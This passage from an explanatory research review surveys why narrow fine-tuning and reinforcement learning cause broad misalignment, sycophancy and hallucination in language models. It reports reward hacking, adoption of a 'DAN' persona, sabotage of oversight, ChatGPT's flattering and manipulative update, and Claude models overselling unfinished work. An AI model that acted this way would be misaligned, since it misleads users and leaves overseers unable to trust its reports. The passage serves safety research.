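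Anna Soligo and colleagues tested this reasoning in "Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard" (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. Roughly, efficiency is how well a solution fits the training data for a given amount of change in the weights, and stability is how well it survives small disturbances. The broad solution did better on both. A model can learn the narrow solution, but trainers have to force it to, for example with a KL penalty on changes to the model's behaviour outside the training domain.

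Zhang and colleagues searched for a naturally occurring narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. A run that found a narrow solution would have fitted the data as well as the others and behaved much better elsewhere. On the largest sets of test questions, when one run fitted the data better than another, it scored at most about 4 points out of 100 higher on general behaviour. Usually, the better a model had learned the bad advice, the worse it behaved in general. The search covered only one model and one dataset, so it does not rule out narrow solutions elsewhere.

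In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) asked whether the broad solution uses something the model already contains. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences from four unrelated domains lay largely along the same few directions, with an overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

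Nadaf then blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

The blocked model did not learn the narrow bad behaviour either, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that the persona causes the breadth. The experiment can't show whether the persona only spreads the behaviour or is needed to learn it at all. Some of Nadaf's other results also fit the persona account poorly. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, no more than models trained on the teaching version (4.5 to 8.0 per cent). The difference in intent, which is central to that account, appeared only in the first training step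 and was small.

Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains increased misalignment. This fits the idea that the model treats bad answers as evidence about their author, since someone who is wrong about medicine, money and sport is probably a bad adviser in general. If the broad effect were instead a by-product of training, because the directions that serve one task happen to affect others, spreading the data might have diluted it. All of these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model.

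### Closeness to the training data

If fine-tuning simply replaced one character with another, the new character should appear whatever the question. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it does not. They selected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations:

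distance = 1 − cosine similarity (prompt, average training prompt)

They then fine-tuned the models and scored how evil each answer was. Prompts close to the training data produced the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

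That figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory. Li and colleagues calculated it on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer, so distance is a weaker predictor for any single prompt. In the advice datasets, prompts that left the model more freedom also tended to lie closer to the training data, which might explain part of the correlation. Insecure code showed the same effect of distance without this confound.

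The format of the training data matters, as the theory suggests. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The misalignment rate was on average 52.5 per cent lower with the code format than with the advice format. Most test questions resemble requests for advice, so they are more similar to the advice data. This may also help explain why insecure code has usually had weaker effects than bad advice.

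The same study gives reason to doubt that there is a single "misalignment direction". Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets end up with very similar directions. In the Olmo model, Li and colleagues found high similarity between the directions for medical and financial advice (0.77), but none between those for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised its misalignment to 15.3 per cent.

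Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models whose system prompt told them to be evil. The correlation between harm and distance averaged −0.75 in the fine-tuned models and −0.08 in the prompted ones. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't install a general evil persona. However, the prompted models varied widely, with correlations of +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo. The fine-tuned Olmo model had almost the same correlation (−0.65), so the test didn't distinguish fine-tuning from an evil prompt in Olmo.

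Distance also leaves out what the model learns. The calculation uses only the prompts, so every test prompt is equally far from two datasets that have the same questions, even if one has good answers and the other has bad ones, and only the bad answers cause much harm. Distance helps to predict *where* the new behaviour will appear, within limits. When Li and colleagues reworded questions or added random tokens to them, harm changed a great deal, and distance hardly predicted those changes.

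Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with the training prompts' activations before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed both. The test prompts' activations before fine-tuning also explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmful the model's answers later became. Much of the rest presumably depends on the training data.

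*Superposition* may explain this local spread. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and strengthening one feature also strengthens its neighbours. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a study of how training on one deliberately chosen stance can produce a whole ideology, cites work by Minegishi and colleagues that explains emergent misalignment this way. It also cites evidence that correlations in the training data determine which features interfere. People who hold one opinion tend to hold certain others, and a model would learn from the same correlations which traits belong to one character. The superposition and persona accounts may therefore describe the same thing at different levels.

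### Damage to the characters or to safety training

Under the persona selection model, fine-tuning leaves a language model's range of characters intact and changes only which of them it plays. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that the range itself deteriorates. They asked models to play 100 characters and to answer 30 moral questions as each one, ten times over, with ratings from 0 to 5.

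The models gave cruder answers after training on insecure code. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and in 73 per cent afterwards. The characters' repeated answers also became less consistent, with a measure of their stability falling by 75 per cent on average across four models. The models kept their scores on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes when looking up numbers in a table, so they had not simply stopped following instructions.

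However, fine-tuning on secure code had much of the same effect. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48 per cent and reduced stability by 60 per cent on average. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on any code, and insecure code makes it worse. The evidence from the models' activations is also modest. In the last layer of one Qwen model, the activations for different characters varied along about 10 per cent fewer effective directions after training on insecure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between insecure and secure code was only half a percentage point.

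In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found that the arrangement of personality traits in activation space stayed very stable after harmful fine-tuning. This is evidence against a general collapse, but the last layers, where Costa and Vicente saw the clearest effect, could still be damaged. Aneja and colleagues also report that removing directions such as the "evil" vector raised misalignment above 40 per cent, while amplifying them reduced it to below 3 per cent. If the "evil" vector simply made a model behave badly, the effects would be reversed. Perhaps a model needs this direction to tell good from bad, so removing it also removes the basis for behaving well.

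The forgetting account is older and simpler. Networks often lose earlier skills when they learn new ones, and safety training is one of the last things a chat model learns. On this view, fine-tuning overwrites some of that training and exposes habits from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. Questions that drew harmful answers from the base model tended to draw them from the fine-tuned models too, although the correlation was weak, at about 0.3 on two larger question sets. Their chemistry data supports the account better. Low-rated answers caused the most misalignment, but the highest-rated answers also caused some, even though a good chemistry answer gives little reason to infer a malicious author.

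Quick recovery from misalignment is weak evidence for any of the accounts. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and nearly eliminated its general misbehaviour with about 120 examples of secure code. Those examples could hardly have retaught the whole of safety training, which suggests that much of it survived and would count against forgetting. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that fast recovery in its own experiments was largely due to differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The study also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

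### What separates the accounts

Several findings do distinguish between the four accounts. In the table, "no prediction" means an account gives no particular reason to expect the result.

| Finding | Persona selection | Closeness to the data | Collapse of characters | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that users asked for causes little shift | Expected | No prediction | Compatible | Unexpected |
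| GPT-4o without safety training shifts about as much | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Unexpected |
| One feature can cause or suppress misbehaviour | Expected | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Harm fades with distance from the training prompts | No prediction | Expected | No prediction | No prediction |
| Role-played answers become extreme and unstable | No prediction | No prediction | Expected | No prediction |
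| Good chemistry answers cause some misalignment | Unexpected | No prediction | Compatible | Expected |

Forgetting is the least likely main cause, mainly because the effect also appeared in the GPT-4o version that had little safety training to forget. It probably contributes, especially when training on harmless data does some damage.

The persona and distance accounts can be combined, even though their authors disagree. In the invented example, two pieces of insecure code raised the probability of "malicious" to 64 per cent. Suppose that evidence from coding counts in full for a question about software but only half as much for one about cooking. The two examples then count as one for the cooking question, and the probability is 20 per cent. For a question so remote that the evidence doesn't count at all, it stays at 1 per cent. A model that worked this way would shift its character, but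 the harm would still fade as questions moved further from the training data. This would also fit Dubiński and colleagues' finding that misalignment can stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data.

The evidence rules out a single evil persona behind every case. The directions for insecure code and bad advice can be unrelated, and Wang and colleagues found that the code-trained model had the most unusual pattern of active features. When Costa and Vicente told unmodified models to play a toxic character, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. But most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated nearly all moral concerns highly, and none of the toxic characters they tried reproduced that profile.

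Allowing for many characters, each tied to certain contexts, makes the persona account more accurate but also harder to refute, because almost any result will fit some character once it is known. A fairer test would be to name the character before training. Li and colleagues' distance measure does give predictions in advance, but it requires access to the model's activations and predicts only which prompts will produce harmful responses.

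The accounts also differ on how much architecture matters. If the characters come from pretraining text and the fine-tuning data selects among them, any design that learns the text well should be open to similar shifts. Architecture matters more in the superposition account. Features overlap because a network has too few dimensions to keep them all separate, so narrow training might affect other behavior less in a wider network, or in one that routes different subjects through different parts.

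## Does reinforcement learning shift personality differently from imitation?

Most of the shifts described so far came from imitating example answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores given to its own answers, usually changes the model less, and the result depends more on how the model behaved beforehand. But reinforcement can turn a slight preference in the scoring into a dominant trait, and it can cause the same broad misalignment as imitating bad examples.

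### How a small preference becomes a trait

Reinforcement fine-tuning usually maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

average reward − β × D(new model ‖ reference model)

For any one prompt, the answer probabilities that maximise it are

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward and put the result back into the objective, which then becomes

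β × log Z − β × D(new model ‖ optimum)

Training cannot change the first term. The divergence D is never negative and is zero only when the model matches the optimum exactly, so the objective is highest at that point.

Suppose a model answers a certain request in a flattering style 30 per cent of the time and in a plain style 70 per cent. The reward model scores flattery at 1.2 and plainness at 1.0. At β = 0.1, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4.

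| | Flattering | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 70% |
| β = 1 | 34% | 66% |
| β = 0.1 | 76% | 24% |
| β = 0.05 | 96% | 4% |

Only the gap between the rewards matters, so the raters didn't have to like flattery much, or even notice it. If 30 per cent of the example answers were flattering, a model that learned to imitate them perfectly would flatter 30 per cent of the time, whatever it did before. Under reinforcement learning, by contrast, the result depends on where the model started. With the same rewards and β = 0.1, a model that began at 5 per cent flattery would end at 28 per cent rather than 76.

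Real training only approximates this optimum, because it works from a limited sample of answers, it usually stops early, and a weight change that improves answers to one prompt also affects answers to others. But the formula reflects a general feature of the method. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement doesn't have to discover good behaviour from scratch, because it starts from a model that already has extensive knowledge and stays close to it.

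### Rewarding wrong answers

Wang and colleagues tested whether a reward alone could cause emergent misalignment. They used OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, which writes out its working (a *chain of thought*) before it answers. In each of four domains (insecure code, health, law and car maintenance), they trained one copy with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and another with a grader that rewarded accurate ones. The graders were language models following written instructions.

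The copies rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned as training went on, substantially so in many of the domains. They also became less coherent, so the team evaluated the last checkpoint at which under 5 per cent of answers were incoherent. The results therefore don't show how far the shift would have gone with more training.

A score contains much less information than example text. In the imitation experiments, a language model wrote the bad answers after being told to be wrong, so the fine-tuned model might have picked up a malicious manner from the wording. That can't have happened here, because o3-mini received only a score for each answer. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

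Under reinforcement learning, an o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard version, whereas safety training had made little difference to GPT-4o under imitation. That o3-mini still refused some requests, so the comparison may understate the effect of safety training.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when the model generates its own training answers, and the formula shows how this could work. If harmful answers score 0.3 more than harmless ones and β is 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a harmful answer by about 20. A model that starts with 1 per cent harmful answers would end with 17 per cent, and one that starts with 10 per cent would end with 69 per cent. Imitating a fixed set of bad answers would instead move both models towards the same behaviour.

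The chains of thought offer some evidence about what the reward changed. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT while it worked out a reply. After training that rewarded wrong answers, it sometimes named another character, such as a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak). Models trained to give bad advice mentioned such characters on many more prompts than models trained to give good advice. The reward was a score and contained no character names, so the model must have learned about these characters earlier. This fits the persona selection model well, although a chain of thought does not always accurately describe how a model reached its answer.

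### When a model exploits its reward

*Reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, is a more realistic danger than a company deliberately rewarding bad advice. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the study showed that models which learned to exploit their rewards in Anthropic's production training environments became broadly misaligned. An ordinary flaw in the scoring was enough to cause this, without harmful examples or a grader designed to reward bad behavior.

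The persona selection model would predict this, because work that only passes the check suggests that the worker is a cheat.

Other studies have found weaker or narrower effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, looked for the same phenomenon outside a company's production training. In a discussion of the results, one of them agreed that misalignment rates were low and error bars fairly wide, which made it hard to conclude much from their tests of inoculation prompting. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Deception was also the behaviour that rose most independently of the others in the imitation experiments, so a test for general malice alone could easily miss this kind of shift.

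A milder version may have reached products. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that, in its author's experience, two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often skipped the harder parts of long, difficult tasks, declared the work finished and played down the problems. The author calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and blames the way companies grade tasks that are hard to check. If a grader notices failures more readily than omissions, a model scores better by silently leaving out whatever it might get wrong.

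This is one person's experience, mostly of work that was harder and more autonomous than usual, and no controlled experiment has shown that the reward is the cause. Some evidence suggests that better training environments help. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has declined across its production models. It could not identify a single root cause of the bias, but it tentatively credits the decline to updated environments for reinforcement and alignment training.

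### Two traits that OpenAI traced to a reward

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

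OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

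That can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose it scores plain answers 0.1 higher than flattering ones, while user feedback scores flattering answers 0.3 higher. Plain answers score 0.06 higher overall if the primary signal has 90 per cent of the weight, but flattering answers score 0.1 higher if each signal has half. At β = 0.1, training on the first mixture would reduce the flattery rate of the model in the table from 30 per cent to 19 per cent, and training on the second would raise it to 54 per cent.

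OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the test and trial results. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up data as the new reward, so if users like flattery, both would favour a model that flatters them.

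OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The thumbs-up reward therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but it may not have been the only cause. OpenAI also saw cases in which the memory feature made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that the feature did so generally.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) offers better evidence. It investigates why the company's models had started to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. "Nerdy", a personality setting that users could choose, produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

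The Nerdy setting's system prompt included instructions to use playful language, which explained part of the habit. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training problems that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave the answers with creature words higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but they tended to appear in the kind of playful writing that scored well.

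OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common under that prompt during training, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The trait spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it, much as the effects of training on bad medical advice spread beyond medicine.

Imitation then helped to preserve the trait. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used the words even more than its predecessor, although it never had a Nerdy setting. Reinforcement learning and imitation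 can thus strengthen each other's effects, and a trait in one model may come from a reward used to train an earlier one.

### Evidence that reinforcement disturbs a model less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found evidence that imitation may be the riskier method, although these cases could suggest that reinforcement is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models by imitation and by reinforcement, using the same prompts and many settings. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

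The team then tested the language models on skills that the training had not covered, including general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and programming. Models trained by reinforcement improved at the new task with hardly any drop in their scores on these tests, while models trained by imitation improved only by losing some of their earlier abilities. The contrast was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains from imitation came with large drops on the other tests.

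To find out why, the researchers used a network small enough to train many times. They first trained it to classify pictures of handwritten digits and of clothes, then trained it further on the digits alone. In this second stage, it only had to get odd or even right, so any even digit was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. The researchers measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothes, then looked for a quantity that predicted it.

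| Measured change in the network | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Size of the change in activations | 0.52 |
| Size of the change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The KL divergence predicted forgetting equally well for imitation and reinforcement. The relationship was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates. So a network can change many of its weights and forget little if its answers on the new task stay similar to its old ones.

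Reinforcement keeps the answers similar because it is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. Suppose that the digit network, shown a 4, gives probabilities of 60 per cent to 4, 10 per cent to 8 and 30 per cent to 5. Removing 5, the wrong answer, and rescaling the others gives 86 per cent for 4 and 14 per cent for 8. This is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes every answer correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain simplifying conditions, reinforcement with a 0-or-1 reward converges to this kind of solution even without a KL penalty. An imitation dataset might instead label every 4 as an 8, which would also be correct under the task's rules but would require a much larger change.

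Reinforcement also differs from imitation in that it makes bad answers less likely. To separate the effects of the two differences, the team compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like full reinforcement. A method that used both good and bad answers from outside sources behaved like imitation. The protection therefore came from learning from the model's own answers, not from making bad answers less likely.

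Imitation can even do better than reinforcement if the examples are right. When the researchers trained the digit network to imitate the labels they had calculated to be closest to its existing predictions, it forgot less than under reinforcement. In a separate check, imitating the answers of a model trained by reinforcement gave the same balance between learning and forgetting as reinforcement did. Forgetting depends on how far the training answers lie from the model's current behaviour, and reinforcement happens to keep that distance short.

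### A short move in a bad direction

RL's Razor and the o3-mini experiment are compatible because they measured different things. In RL's Razor, Shenfeld and colleagues measured lost abilities, and none of their tests was designed to detect a change of character. The imitation experiments with bad answers showed that a model can become malicious without losing much ability.

KL divergence also measures the size of a change but not its direction. If a model's harmful answers rise from 1 to 17 per cent, the divergence is about 0.34. If another model used to open half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and now uses "Sure" 95 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.49. A KL penalty would therefore discourage this trivial change more than the rise in harmful answers.

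Reinforcement learning finds a solution that scores well and requires only a small change to the model, so whether it preserves the model's personality depends on what is rewarded. When correct answers to chemistry questions are rewarded, the smallest change that scores well may leave the Assistant's character almost untouched. When wrong answers about cars are rewarded, the smallest change may be to adopt a reckless or malicious character that the model can already play.

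In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the same harmless data with six objectives. After long training, models trained by plain imitation agreed more with questionnaire statements expressing narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, while models trained by imitation with a KL penalty showed no significant change. This supports the view that distance from the original model matters more than whether the training is imitation or reinforcement, though questionnaire answers are weak evidence about behaviour.

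Resistance to jailbreaks followed a different pattern. The penalty slowed the growth of vulnerability in longer training runs. But averaged over runs of all lengths on school mathematics, 11.5 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the penalised models, compared with 8.5 per cent against models trained by plain imitation. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own answers, so their results apply only to the penalty.

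### Does heavy reinforcement still select among characters?

The preference for nearby solutions helps only if a good solution is nearby. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied what happens when a model has to learn something new. RLVR is reinforcement learning with an automatic check on the final answer. This check doesn't constrain the reasoning before the answer. Sullivan and Koller prove that the reasoning can therefore move arbitrarily far from ordinary human language while the reward keeps rising. Imitation limits this drift because its training examples are fixed and include the reasoning.

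Because a proof that drift is possible doesn't show that it will happen, the researchers trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, by reinforcement and by imitation, with five runs of each. They then gave parts of each model's reasoning to three chat models, without the original question, and had them guess the answer the trained model would reach. If the chat models guessed less accurately, the reasoning had presumably become harder to follow.

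| Model | Problems solved before training | Solved after reinforcement | Legibility, compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

The "before" column counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because the untrained models tended to keep going and invent more questions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop, and its reasoning stayed as legible under reinforcement as under imitation. Llama and Gemma had to learn most of the skill, and their reasoning became harder to follow under reinforcement. The gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. This is a plausible limit on RL's Razor, but the evidence comes from three small models and one dataset.

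The drift also differed between runs. Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement runs understood one another's reasoning less well than models from separate imitation runs did, even though each pair had the same starting point and training problems. If reinforcement only selected a character that the model already contained, one might expect separate runs to arrive at similar characters. But Sullivan and Koller did not test how the models treated users, and odd language in the reasoning does not necessarily mean an odd personality.

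The optimum formula can support either side of the dispute. It multiplies probabilities that the model already assigns, which looks like selection. But a language model gives almost any text some small probability, and the multiplier can be enormous. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million and a reward 1.0 higher than everything else would rise to about 2 per cent at β = 0.1, and to 99.8 per cent at β = 0.05. In practice the model would almost never produce such a behaviour during training, so there would be nothing to reward. Training could still reach it in stages if each rewarded step made the next one more likely. After enough steps, the model may behave in ways that no character in its pretraining text ever did.

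Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that personas will continue to explain most of what chat models do. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. They cite conflicting evidence on this. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, but small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Second, they argue that an existing ability to simulate people is a convenient basis for any assistant that talks to users, so training should reuse it before building a new source of goal-directed behaviour, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals.

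Marks and colleagues also accept that reinforcement can produce goal-directed behaviour without any persona. Networks that began with random weights and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. Much longer post-training would make similar persona-free behaviour more likely in a language model. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism learns to switch between personas. A model trained to keep people talking might switch characters until the user responds, so that the whole system pursues engagement even though none of its characters has that aim.

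*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account for current models but argues that it will fail under much heavier reinforcement learning. No text in the corpus describes how a real superintelligence behaves, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate its character. The essay predicts that the result would differ from what people want, because repeated rewards for solving programming and mathematics problems are nothing like the way people develop their values. One reply objects that the model would never suddenly have to invent a new character, and that traits strengthened throughout training would mostly persist. Hidden flaws would persist too, which makes the rewards used now more important.

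Reinforcement learning could also gradually distort the Assistant until it resembles no familiar character, a possibility between selecting an existing character and creating something entirely new. There are hints that rewarding models for answers that can be checked makes the Assistant more rigid. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) compared how much models' performance varied when prompts told them to adopt different personas. It varied less for Qwen3 models, whose post-training relies on such rewards directly or through imitation of a model trained with them, than for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. But a test with a "kindergartener" persona on mathematics problems suggested that this kind of training favours standard problem-solving over staying in character. The three families also differ in their data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

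Marks and colleagues did not find that personas became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they present this as an impression, not a measurement. A Redwood Research post shows why measuring this would be difficult. Claude oversold unfinished work, but when the author asked whether it had really followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. The post leaves open whether the Assistant persona had become one that oversells its work but won't lie when asked directly, or whether it was still honest and the overselling came from habits outside any persona.

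## Why can a model become less factual after reinforcement fine-tuning?

Reinforcement fine-tuning on problems with checkable answers usually makes a model better at those problems, but it can also make the model answer questions it should decline. The main cause is scoring that gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. A guess can then raise the score but can't lower it, so the model learns to guess even though it hasn't forgotten any facts. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, learning new facts from examples can damage the model's existing knowledge.

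### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 10 per cent sure of an answer earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. OpenAI's paper on hallucination proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, however unsure the model is.

A penalty for errors changes the choice. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs k, a model whose chance of being right is p can expect a guess to earn

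p − k × (1 − p)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores zero, guessing has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than k / (1 + k). The model should therefore guess when it is more than 50 per cent sure if k = 1, 75 per cent if k = 3, and 90 per cent if k = 9. As k rises, the model should answer fewer questions, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

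OpenAI's argument is mainly about tests. It examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth uses a ten-point scale, on which an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains something invented. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they tend to favor models that guess.

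Reinforcement learning with an automatic check applies the same rule more directly, because training uses the score to update the weights. If the check gives one point for the correct product of two numbers and zero for any other reply, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

The gaps in a model's knowledge arise earlier, in pretraining. A model has to memorise facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, one by one. OpenAI proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the share of such facts that a base model with well-calibrated probabilities gets wrong will be at least about as large as the share that appears only once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The proof covers only base models, but it holds whether or not they write one word at a time. Later training can teach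 a model to abstain on those questions if the reward makes abstaining worthwhile.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed how accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy, a consistency check in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They tested four leading models of 2025 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with and without the check. The table gives the results as shares of all questions. The error rates are calculated from the study's scores for accuracy and for right answers minus wrong ones.

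| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed a third of Claude's errors and about two thirds of the other models' errors. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved every model's score under every rule they tried. When the rule had no penalty for errors, they had the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain.

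Stating the rule helped even without the check. GPT-5's score (right answers minus wrong ones) rose from 5 to 18 points when the question made clear that errors were penalized. GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, overtook o4-mini in accuracy once the rule was in the question, so its lower accuracy on the standard test came from guessing less often, not from having less knowledge. But the models did not fully adapt to the penalty. When an error lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

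These models are about a year old, and Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate shows that a leading model doesn't have to guess often.

### The hallucination tax

Commercial models go through many kinds of training, so we can't tell from their error rates what reinforcement contributed. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested four small open-weight models before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on about 40,000 competition math problems, with a reward of 1 for the right answer.

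To test whether models decline to answer when they should, researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable problems so that they could no longer be solved. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The rewritten version omits where the list starts, so many answers are possible. After ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning, a model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

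Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know, but after training, all four models refused less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. The largest drops exceeded 80 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from refusing 30 per cent of one set of word problems to refusing 8 per cent. These models had rarely refused before, so the training removed a weak habit. But the training had covered only mathematics, and one of the three sets was factual, with questions such as where all aliens are located. The models had become more willing to guess outside the training domain, which is a mild personality shift.

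Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the model a point for answering "I don't know" to those. Each cell below compares ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning with training on this mixed set.

| Model | Unanswerable maths refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | School maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
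| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
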